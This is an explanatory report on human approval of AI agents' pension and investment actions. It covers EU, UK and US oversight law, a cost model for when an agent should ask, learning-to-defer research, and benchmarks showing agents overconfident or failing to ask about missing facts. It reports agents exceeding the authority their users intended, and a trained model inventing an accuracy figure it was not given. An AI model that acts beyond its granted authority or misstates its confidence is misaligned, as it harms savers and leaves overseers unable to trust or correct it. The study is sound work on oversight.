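Data-protection law deals with whether a person took part in a decision, while the EU's AI Act deals more with whether the system lets people do so properly. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

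Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when evidence contradicts it. The developer must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. This requirement is modest, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve every wrong recommendation. The article sets no minimum catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer stops. A developer could therefore meet the wording with a training module and an on-screen warning, although a regulator might dispute that this made oversight effective.

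Article 14 will not apply to most pension investment decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It also includes public authorities' use of AI to decide who receives essential benefits, which may cover some state pensions. Choosing a pension fund's investments is not on the list, and neither is recommending a fund or a new provider to a saver. Both of the invented cases would therefore fall outside the list even if they took place in the EU.

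The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. An EU lender whose AI system scores loan applicants therefore has about another year to prepare. EU pension funds, whether or not they use AI, must already follow the older prudent-person rule, which requires them to invest in the best long-term interests of their members as a whole.

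### Who stays accountable

UK trustees have received the most new guidance. The pensions blogger Tapper (2026), in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*, reproduces the seven principles that the Regulator issued on 29 October, including that human responsibility "remains central". According to Mayer Brown, the full guidance says that where AI significantly influences a decision, trustees should be able to explain which service they or their advisers used, what it relied on, what checks people made, why they accepted or rejected the output, and who decided. For the £200 million switch, a minute reading "the board approved the paper" would record only who decided.

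The guidance creates no new legal duties, but it may still be demanding. In Actuarial Post's *Responses to TPRs AI guidance*, Paul McGlone of the consultancy Aon says that no scheme can yet claim to do everything in the guidance. In an earlier Aon survey of 61 defined benefit schemes, 76% reported some use of AI by trustees, Tapper notes. A working group convened by the Regulator launched a practical guide on 24 November, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026). The government plans to add AI to trustee training and to make chairs assess the mix of skills on their boards, A&O Shearman reports, and it is preparing guidance on trustees' duties to members.

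The binding duties are older and don't mention AI. A switch of this size would probably require trustees to revise their written investment principles. Before they do so, UK regulations require them to consult the employer and to obtain and consider written advice from a person they reasonably believe to have the right ability and experience. An AI agent is not a person in law, so its analysis cannot meet this requirement alone. An investment consultant can adopt the analysis and sign the advice, but the trustees then need some reason to believe that the consultant checked it.

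The Regulator says that trustees remain accountable when they delegate, but this does not make them liable for every loss. Under the Pensions Act 1995, trustees who delegate investment decisions to an authorised fund manager are not responsible for the manager's mistakes if they took reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager had suitable knowledge and experience and was working competently. Trustees who run an AI agent themselves may not have that protection, because software is not an authorised fund manager. If the agent sells the wrong £200 million of shares, the trustees could perhaps claim only against the supplier, whose contract may cap what it pays.

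Financial firms, by contrast, work under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives responsible for particular areas of a firm. The regime covers advice firms, fund managers and personal pension providers, but generally not pension trustees. When a firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the Financial Conduct Authority can take action against her if it shows that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. An employee who approves an agent's proposals has to act with due skill, care and diligence. But the executive decides how many proposals the employee must review in an hour, and she would find it hard to defend an impossible workload as a reasonable step.

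In the United States, ERISA requires fiduciaries of an employee benefit plan to act in the interests of its members. Anyone who has discretionary control over the plan's assets or gives it investment advice for a fee is a fiduciary, whatever their job title. Fiduciaries must act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of someone familiar with such matters, and may have to repay losses from their own money. Relying on an expert does not automatically excuse them. *Howard v. Shay* (1996) concerned the sale of an employee plan's shares based on an outside valuation. A federal appeals court held that fiduciaries who rely on an expert must investigate the expert's qualifications, provide complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonably justified. The court had a human valuer in mind, but these steps transfer well to an AI agent. The last would be difficult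 to satisfy if nobody could explain how the agent reached its answer.

ERISA has a different rule for members who choose their own investments. If a plan meets certain conditions, its fiduciaries are not liable for losses that result from a member's choice, although they remain responsible for selecting and monitoring the funds on offer. A member who follows her own AI agent's advice to put everything in one of those funds would therefore usually bear any loss herself.

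FINRA came closest to discussing approval steps directly. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned brokers that agents may act without human validation and approval, may exceed the authority their user intended, and may reason in so many steps that firms cannot easily audit them. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a human, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict what they can do. The report imposes no new requirements, but FINRA's existing, binding rule that brokers supervise their business also covers their use of AI. Customers who connect their own agents to a brokerage account, as Robinhood allows, have less protection, because the US duty to recommend only what is in a customer's best interest applies to recommendations the broker makes.

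### When the decision concerns no one in particular

CFI.co claims that data-protection rules leave a gap for agents that manage funds. The claim holds under the ICO's draft, because the £200 million switch is not a decision about a person. Even if the trustees approved the switch without reading anything, no member would gain a right to human intervention under Article 22C.

The agent does use personal information, since it compares investments with the scheme's future payments, which depend on thousands of members' ages and salaries. A member might cite this, and the ICO's broad definition of a decision, to argue that someone must review the trade. However, the records only feed into a total, and the agent draws no conclusion about any individual from them. The scheme still has to keep the records accurate and secure, but that does not require anyone to review the trade.

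A small change in design can make the rules apply again. Suppose the trustees of a defined contribution scheme decide that every member should move from shares to bonds over the ten years before retirement. Software that carries out this decision applies a rule people have already set, which the ICO compares to a shop's system accepting only the payment cards the owner has chosen. If instead an agent estimates each member's tolerance for risk from their pay, age and past behaviour, and then picks a mix of shares and bonds for them, it evaluates personal information and affects their financial circumstances, one of the areas the ICO lists as potentially significant. The safeguards would probably apply only to the second system, even though the two might place identical trades for the same member.

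Trustees' duties cover the fund-wide switch, but they protect members differently from data-protection law. Trustees must act carefully and take proper advice, and a member can complain to the Pensions Ombudsman or sue if they do not. She cannot insist that a person reconsider the switch, and no rule requires the trustees to review each trade before it happens. She may also struggle to show a loss, because a bad investment may cost members of a defined benefit scheme nothing unless the employer fails. The employer's shareholders, who are not members of the scheme, may have the strongest reason to complain about a careless approval.

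Trustees can close much of this gap by applying the ICO's criteria to large investment decisions, even though the law does not require it. A board could require someone with authority and training to examine the agent's data before any trade that would take the fund outside its agreed limits.

### Who bears the loss when the advice was bad

The 58-year-old saver is in the weakest position if her agent is a general-purpose assistant rather than a service from an authorised financial firm. The Pensions Regulator describes such tools as unregulated and lists liability for decisions among their risks. Few savers have acted on their advice so far. In the survey by Burges Salmon and the pensions administrator, 9% of the 1,690 members had used AI to look into pensions. Of those, 6% had changed their pension as a result, which is about nine people. Another 52% would consider doing so.

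If the assistant overlooks the guaranteed annuity and the saver approves the transfer, she loses £4,000 a year for life. If her old scheme made the checks that UK transfer rules require, it followed a valid instruction. Her new provider sold her the pension she asked for. The assistant's developer is not an authorised firm, so she cannot take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against such firms, and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme will not pay for the assistant's mistake. She could sue the developer, but she would have to prove that it owed her a duty and that its error caused her loss. The developer would probably point to her approval of the transfer and to terms stating that the assistant does not give financial advice. Consumer law limits how far a business can rely on unfair terms, but she bears the whole loss unless her claim succeeds.

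One legal route could move the loss to the new provider. Under UK financial services law, a customer may be able to cancel an agreement with an authorised firm, and recover money and compensation, if it resulted from regulated activity by someone who lacked authorisation. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a man unwind a pension on this basis after an unauthorised business advised him to transfer his savings to the provider and invest in storage units. The saver could argue that an AI assistant's recommendation to move her pot to a named provider is also regulated advice. The point is open, as the Pensions Regulator lists how the boundary between advice and guidance applies to these tools as a risk. Her case would differ from *Adams*, though, because the business there employed human salespeople who dealt with the provider. A court can also uphold an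 agreement where it considers that fair, and it might do so for a provider that did not know an AI assistant was involved.

The same bad recommendation has different consequences if a professional passes it on. If the saver's financial adviser had copied the assistant's answer into a report, the adviser's firm would be responsible for the advice. The saver could complain to the firm and then to the ombudsman, and the compensation scheme might pay if the firm had collapsed. Trustees who relied on the assistant for the £200 million switch would have to defend their own decision, and could not blame a tool they had no good reason to trust. The saver is using the assistant without a professional, so nobody else is obliged to check its answer.

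## How an agent decides when to stop and ask

If nobody else has to check the assistant's answer, the saver depends on her agent to stop before it makes the transfer. Unless its developer makes it stop every time, the agent has to compare the harm a review might prevent with the trouble the review causes.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent has a proposal ready, with a probability p that it is wrong. Carrying out a wrong proposal loses L, and carrying out a sound one gains G. If the agent acts without asking, the expected result is

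(1 − p)·G − p·L

If it asks, the approver stops a wrong proposal with probability d, the catch rate. She also refuses a sound one with probability f, and the review and delay cost c whatever she answers. The expected result is then

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·G − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking gives the net value of the question:

V = p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·G

For the saver's £200,000 pot, let L be £40,000, which is ten years of the extra £4,000 a year that her guaranteed annuity would pay. G is £2,000, a little over three years of lower charges. Asking costs £60, which is £50 for a month's delay plus £10 for her time. Suppose 2% of such proposals are wrong, and she would catch 60% of those and refuse 5% of the sound ones. The review then prevents an expected loss of £480 (2% × 60% × £40,000), but she turns down an expected £98 in gains (98% × 5% × £2,000).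 Subtracting the £98 and the £60 from the £480 gives a V of £322, so the agent should ask.

Asking is worthwhile even with a fairly poor reviewer, since V stays positive until the catch rate falls to 19.75%. A poor estimate of p does more damage. If the agent puts p at 0.2%, it calculates that a review would prevent £48 of losses and cost about £160, so it transfers the pot without asking. If p is actually 2%, skipping the review loses £322 of expected value, or £322,000 across 1,000 savers in the same position. The break-even point is a p of about 0.66%, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99.3% sure.

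V compares asking only with acting. The agent can also refuse to act, which leaves the pot where it is and counts as zero in the table.

| Chance the proposal is wrong | Catch rate | Act without asking | Ask | Refuse to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | £1,160 | £1,482 | £0 |
| 2% | 10% | £1,160 | £1,082 | £0 |
| 10% | 60% | −£2,200 | £50 | £0 |
| 10% | 20% | −£2,200 | −£1,550 | £0 |

With a 10% chance of error and a 20% catch rate, asking is £650 better than acting, but the saver's expected loss is still £1,550. The agent should leave the pot alone and tell her why. If it checked only that V was positive, it would send a bad proposal to someone who would probably accept it.

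When the chance of error is 2% and the catch rate is 10%, the arithmetic favours acting without asking. But the 2% is itself an estimate, so for a transfer that might permanently give up a guarantee, this result is a better reason to improve the review than to drop it. The formula also gives one loss of £40,000 the same weight as twenty missed gains of £2,000. Few people with a single pension pot would consider these equal, so a careful designer would set L above the cash loss.

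### From reject rules to learning to defer

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than AI agents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. The system finds the most likely category and rejects the case if that category's probability falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a constant loss of c, the system should classify the case only when that probability is at least 1 − c.

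For the transfer, £60 divided by £40,000 is 0.15%, so the threshold is 99.85%, stricter than the 99.3% above. It is stricter because Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to each rejection and leaves out what happens next, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer catches every error and never refuses a sound proposal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that used remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A pension agent might need one threshold for fund switches and another for transfers.

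*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added the option of asking the user a question. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. The program could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if she doesn't, so its expected value changes linearly with the probability. Doing nothing has the highest expected value when the probability is low, going ahead when it is high, and asking usually when it is in between.

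In an invented example, doing nothing scores 1 if the user doesn't want help and 0.4 if she does. Asking scores 0.8 and 0.9 in the same two cases, and acting scores 0 and 1. The program should ask when the probability that she wants help is between about 29% and 89%. If she is busy with something else, an unwanted action annoys her more, so the program needs a higher probability before it acts. LookOut only had to work out what its user wanted, but the saver's agent also has to consider whether what she wants would harm her, because it can be 99% sure that she wants lower charges and still lose her guarantee.

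*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced Chow's fixed penalty with the human's error on the same case, in a method called learning to defer. During training, a model that passes a case to the human is penalized for the human's mistake, so it learns to hand over the cases the human handles better and keep the rest. The paper's example is a type of skin cancer without pigment, which a model is bad at detecting. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. If the human's loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to Chow's.

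Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second model standing in for the human. In one test, they reversed 30% of the stand-in's predictions for younger defendants and for male patients. The deferring model then sent it fewer cases from those groups and more from the others, and the best combinations were more accurate than either model alone. But a tired human reviewer's mistakes may follow no pattern that a model could learn.

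Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add "defer" to the categories a model can choose from. They train the model on examples that record both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the correct category, and also rewards "defer" when the expert was right. They prove that a model that minimises this training objective perfectly will follow the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Because the model learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong.

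Both methods need records of what the approver decided and what turned out to be right. An administrator whose staff review 2,000 suspected deaths a year could collect enough. The saver may approve two or three transfers in her life and not learn for decades whether they were wise, so her agent would have to rely on data about other people. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers. Schemes that can choose between reviewers could also use the methods that *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites for deferring to several experts and controlling each one's workload.

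### Why calibration matters

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 98% of the proposals it calls 98% certain are sound. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

A calibrated agent can still be useless for escalation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated. If 2% of transfers are wrong, an agent that reports 98% confidence in every transfer is calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify the wrong ones. The agent also needs discrimination, which means giving lower confidence to the proposals that are wrong. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct proposal gets a higher confidence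 score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A firm can allow for an agent's poor calibration if it knows how reported confidence relates to accuracy. Asia Asset Management's *Governed autonomy* (2025) describes a hypothetical credit system that is right only 65% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The firm wants the decisions the system makes alone to be 90% reliable, so it sets the confidence threshold at 92% and sends everything below that to a person. The 90% is an average over all decisions above the threshold, so those just above it may be less reliable. The article also recommends lower thresholds for critical functions such as fraud detection, which is backwards under its own formula because a lower threshold lets the system act alone more often.

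A pension transfer needs much finer calibration than this. The agent that failed to ask was only 1.8 percentage points too confident, and a short trial might not reveal the problem. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 test transfers without an error. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analysed agents that hand work to a stronger model and found that calibration limits the avoidable loss and that confident errors do the most damage.

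### Tests of whether agents know when to ask

Published tests have found much larger gaps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after the work | AUROC |
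|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

These scores would be a poor basis for escalation, because the agents were too confident and could barely tell good work from bad. Predictions made before any work began were slightly better at telling them apart, though the differences were not statistically significant. This is perhaps because finished code looks convincing, and a neatly completed transfer form could have the same effect.

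Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs first reduced the share of failed tasks that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52. For the GPT model, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad work by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration for that model by applying a simple statistical correction to the original scores.

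*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. One request, for instance, was for the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it supplied a missing fact only if the question was about that fact. The results for the 150 database tasks were as follows.

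| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The fall in solved tasks is partly due to the study's design, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and one missing fact was enough for failure. The share of missing facts that each agent asked about is a fairer measure. On the software tasks, this share was higher for the two GPT models but much lower for the other two, and even the best model asked about only 36% of the missing facts. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could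 explore the database but only 11% when it saw only the task description. A pension agent that asks all its questions at the start could likewise miss a guarantee buried in an old policy document.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) comes closest to testing a financial decision. It used 20,000 loan applications and asked eight models to predict whether a lender had approved each one, with similar tasks for hotel bookings, online comments and films. Each model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, then chose whether to act on its own prediction or hand the case to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when accuracy was about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, reached that point at 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted how cautious a model would be.

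When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some comments. A bank that checked only the average would have thought the model well calibrated, because its estimates averaged 80% and its true accuracy was 78%.

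The experiment also tested whether models take costs into account. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. Stating the cost barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate of correct choices rose from 62% to 64%. When it could also reason at length, it reached 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both changes. Further training brought the Qwen model to 100%, but when it no longer received the accuracy figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

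These loan tests counted a prediction as correct if it matched the lender's decision, so a model could score well by repeating a lender's mistakes. The highest ratio of error cost to review cost used in training was also only 50 to 1, whereas a £40,000 loss against a £60 review is about 667 to 1. Good results at 4 to 1 may therefore not carry over to a pension transfer.

Newer models still ask mainly when the user wants to be consulted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found that agents carrying out actions asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already told them. A saver who says "just get it done" may therefore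 unintentionally prevent most of an agent's questions.

An agent can get the right result even when it should have stopped to ask. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents chose the right item after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request, so it was right by luck. A firm that tests only whether the right transfer went through would count such guesses as good judgement.

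### Fixed rules, confidence and separate checkers

A developer can base the decision to stop on a fixed rule, on the agent's own confidence, or on a separate checker.

| Trigger | Example for the saver's transfer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Stop before any pension transfer | Works even if the agent is confidently wrong | Misses whatever its author did not foresee |
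| Agent's own confidence | Stop if less than 99.3% sure | Can pick up oddities that no rule covers | Fails when the agent is overconfident |
| Separate checker | Stop unless the old scheme confirms there is no guarantee | Can bring in information the agent lacks | May share the agent's blind spots |

Fixed escalation rules don't depend on the agent's probability estimates, so they still work when the agent is overconfident. For agents that make payments and trades, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends escalation when there is a new counterparty, an unusual amount, a change in permissions or a high-impact trade. Such rules produce false alarms because they treat a well-researched transfer the same as a careless one.

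Confidence triggers can reduce false alarms if the confidence scores are reliable. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence or can read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes a sales agent that prepares quotes, uses the probabilities because stated confidence tends to be too high. It sets the thresholds to meet a target error rate.

Confidence scores tend to be least reliable on the hardest work. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that the scores were worst at separating right answers from wrong ones where the models were least accurate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search tools made agents systematically overconfident. The saver's agent would probably do both kinds of work, reading old pension statements and searching the web for a cheaper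 provider. Someone might also manipulate an agent into appearing certain, so *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests that unusually high confidence in an ambiguous situation may itself deserve a review.

A separate checker can be a second model that estimates whether the first is right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses one for content moderation and sets the threshold for sending a case to a reviewer based on the cost of an error and the cost of the reviewer's time. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from a model's internal activity while it worked, and did better than methods that use only its output. They tested three fairly small models on coding and database tasks. A firm that rents a large model over the internet usually cannot see its internal activity, so it could not use this method.

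Adding more models to check a recommendation doesn't necessarily add independent opinions. Kaddour and colleagues had their three models predict, before each programming task began, whether the work would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A second model that reads the same pension statement may make the same mistake as the first. The old scheme's record of guarantees is a better check because it contains information the statement leaves out.

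The three triggers work best together if any one of them is enough to stop the agent, so that high confidence can never override a fixed rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that works this way. An agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Under this rule, the agent that was 99.8% sure would still have had to ask the saver, because it could not undo the transfer.

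### Whom to ask, and what to do while waiting

The best person to ask depends on why the agent stopped. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to act labels its reason as, for example, insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. The system then sends the case to a suitable person or group. If the agent stops very often, the firm can look for missing tools, unclear policies or badly chosen limits.

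| Why the agent stopped | Saver's transfer | Trustees' £200m switch | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Old scheme's administrator | Actuary or investment consultant | Hold, and chase the reply |
| The purpose is unclear | The saver | The trustees who wrote the mandate | Hold |
| The action exceeds its authority | The saver, after advice if the law requires it | The full board | Try the agreed deputy, then hold |
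| The instruction may be fraudulent | The saver, on a phone number already on file | The scheme's fraud contact | Freeze the payment |

Asking the right person can matter more than fine-tuning a threshold. Suppose the saver's transfer could go wrong only by losing a guarantee. She might catch 60% of such errors from memory, while an administrator who checks the policy record might catch 95%. If the administrator takes a month, at a cost of £50, and never wrongly reports a guarantee, asking the administrator is worth £710, more than twice the £322 from asking the saver. She still has to approve the transfer, but she will have the administrator's answer when she decides.

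A request needs a deadline and a default action for the agent to take if nobody replies in time. *CHAP* lets an agent offer a few fixed answers and apply a default once the time runs out. In its example, a customer with two orders asks to cancel one without saying which. A default is reasonable there if the customer can easily place the order again. LookOut withdrew its offer of help after a wait, which was longer when it estimated that the user was likely to want help. Silence counts as a refusal for a transfer, a withdrawal or a new recipient, so the agent's default for each should be to hold.

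The deadline should reflect the cost of waiting. Each extra month costs the saver £50, so it would take more than six months after the first to use up the £322. Her agent has time to send reminders and wait for her to return from holiday. Trustees may have only days, as in 2022, so the deputies they name for urgent decisions need the authority to approve as well as refuse.

The agent should turn to a deputy only when the approver has not answered. If she refuses, it should not send the same proposal to someone else or reword it until somebody agrees. It can ask again if the facts change, for example if the administrator confirms in writing that there was never a guarantee.

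Pausing is safe only if the agent can leave things as they are. Once the agent has sold the saver's funds, waiting keeps her money in cash, an investment that nobody chose. The agent should therefore ask before it starts anything it cannot leave half finished. If it has to stop later, because a new provider rejects the application or a price moves sharply, it should follow a plan she agreed to at the start.

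The agent can often do part of the work while it waits. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. The saver's agent can request a transfer quotation, ask about guarantees and fill in the form without submitting it, so she loses nothing if she later says no.

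A partial step is acceptable if it would still make sense after a refusal and does not make refusing harder. Transferring £20,000 of the £200,000 as a trial could fail both conditions, since under some policies even a partial transfer might end the guarantee. The trustees' agent has more room, because the two percentage points of leeway in its mandate would let it sell almost £40 million of shares without a new approval. It should do so only if that sale is worthwhile on its own. If it sells just to start the £200 million switch, the board will be considering a decision that the agent has already begun to carry out.

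## What the approver sees and what the approval covers

An agent can stop for approval at the right moment and still get a bad answer if its request leaves out what matters. The saver may open the request on a bus, and she has probably never compared two pensions before. The request has to give her enough information to decide, and her approval should cover only that transfer.

### What a request must contain

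| The request gives | Why she needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact action and total amount | "Improve my pension" could mean almost anything, and a total shows her the whole plan instead of its first step |
| The recipient, and whether it is new | A fraudster depends on her overlooking this line |
| What she gives up | Her balance doesn't show guarantees |
| The cost, in pounds | Few people can turn 0.3% a year into money in their heads |
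| The case for doing nothing | Without it, refusing looks like a missed chance |
| The reason the agent is asking | It directs her to the part that needs her judgement |
| What remains uncertain | She can ask someone before she answers |
| The last moment to reverse | She learns how long she has to change her mind |

If the new provider pays the agent's developer, the request should disclose that alongside the cost. A poor request for the saver's transfer might read:

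> Good news! We've found a better home for your pension. Switch now and save £600 a year in charges.
>
> Accept / Not now

A better one, if the old scheme has confirmed the guaranteed annuity, would be:

> Transfer your whole pension pot, worth about £200,000 today, from your former employer's scheme to Example Pensions, which you have not used before. It would go into the Example Mixed Fund.
>
> You would save about £600 a year in charges. Your money would be in cash for about two weeks. If markets rose 1% in that time, you would miss about £2,000. If they fell, you would avoid a similar loss.
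>
> You would permanently lose the right to a guaranteed income of £18,000 a year for life. The same pot would buy about £14,000 a year elsewhere today. Your old scheme confirmed this right on 1 December (open its letter). You may have to take regulated advice before giving it up.
>
> If you do nothing, you keep the guarantee and the higher charge.
>
> We need your answer because only you know whether you will want a guaranteed income. We have not confirmed whether the guarantee applies if you retire before 65. Your old scheme can tell you.
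>
> You can cancel until your old scheme sells your investments, on 11 January at the earliest. This request expires on 18 December.
>
> Keep my pension where it is / Ask my old scheme / Transfer

Every word of the poor request could be true, but its "Not now" option doesn't let her refuse for good. The better request shows that she would give up £4,000 a year of income to save £600 a year. Some savers would still transfer, because a woman in poor health, or one who plans to draw her pot in stages, may have little use for an annuity.

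A longer request would not necessarily be better, since a Citigroup trader once dismissed a 711-line warning. The same eight items also work for the trustees' £200 million switch. In that case, the fund gives up the extra return the trustees expected from shares, and the trustees can reverse the decision without dealing costs only before the first trade.

### Explanations and errors

Experiments only partly support the idea that giving reasons helps the saver notice a mistake. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the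 maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review that reports both findings, adds that the effect also depends on how much people know about the subject.

Some later studies have found that explanations don't improve people's ability to reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct recommendations without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations with this effect would help a nervous saver who refuses sound transfers, but they would not help her reject a bad transfer that put her guarantee at risk.

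People can also value explanations that don't help them catch errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a test in which about 200 people judged claims with an AI's help. They rated explanations of its verdict, and of its uncertainty, as more helpful than no explanation, but they relied on its wrong verdicts about as often with explanations as without. One participant did report spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. A pension provider that only asks customers whether its approval screen was helpful will learn little about how often they catch errors.

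The effect also varies with the audience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When a wrong suggestion contradicted their first choice and came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced participants more often than text explanations did, in 59.0% of cases.

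No single format has worked best for every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies, in which explanations from a language model produced the highest rate of recovery from AI errors on one task and the lowest on another, where the differences were not statistically significant.

These experiments are quite different from a decision about one's own pension, but the maze result suggests that designers should make the most important claim quick to check. "This provider offers better value" gives the saver nothing to verify, whereas a link to the letter from her old scheme lets her check the guarantee in a minute. The link helps only if she opens it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites evidence that people must engage with explanations before they can use them to verify an AI's decision.

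### Evidence the agent did not choose

An accurate explanation can still mislead if the agent selected the evidence behind it. If the agent read only the annual statements, the saver could check every figure in its explanation without learning about the annuity. Trustees have the same problem if their investment consultant comments on a paper whose assumptions all came from the agent.

Commercial interests can influence the selection too. Mills warns that the owner of the AI layer through which people search for and compare products may influence which ones they see and their ranking. In Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, Lee Campbell, who leads identity and authentication for Android at Google, points out that a customer can now complete a purchase without loading the merchant's own service. This makes it harder for merchants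 to ensure that the agent accurately represents their offer and its conditions. An agent could easily leave out a guarantee in an old pension, for example.

The approver therefore needs at least one source that the agent neither chose nor can edit. The old scheme could send its record of guarantees straight to the saver's approval screen. For the trustees, the consultant could recalculate the switch from the scheme's own data and ask which asset mixes the agent had rejected. Conflicting information may also make people more careful. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Both explanations came from the AI, so this is only indirect evidence that a conflicting outside source would have the same effect.

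*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that help people understand the AI from methods, such as a forced delay, that encourage them to weigh the evidence themselves. A letter from the old scheme belongs to the second group, because the saver can compare it with the agent's summary. But the letter may be wrong, and she cannot learn from it whether she will want an annuity.

### Tying an approval to one action

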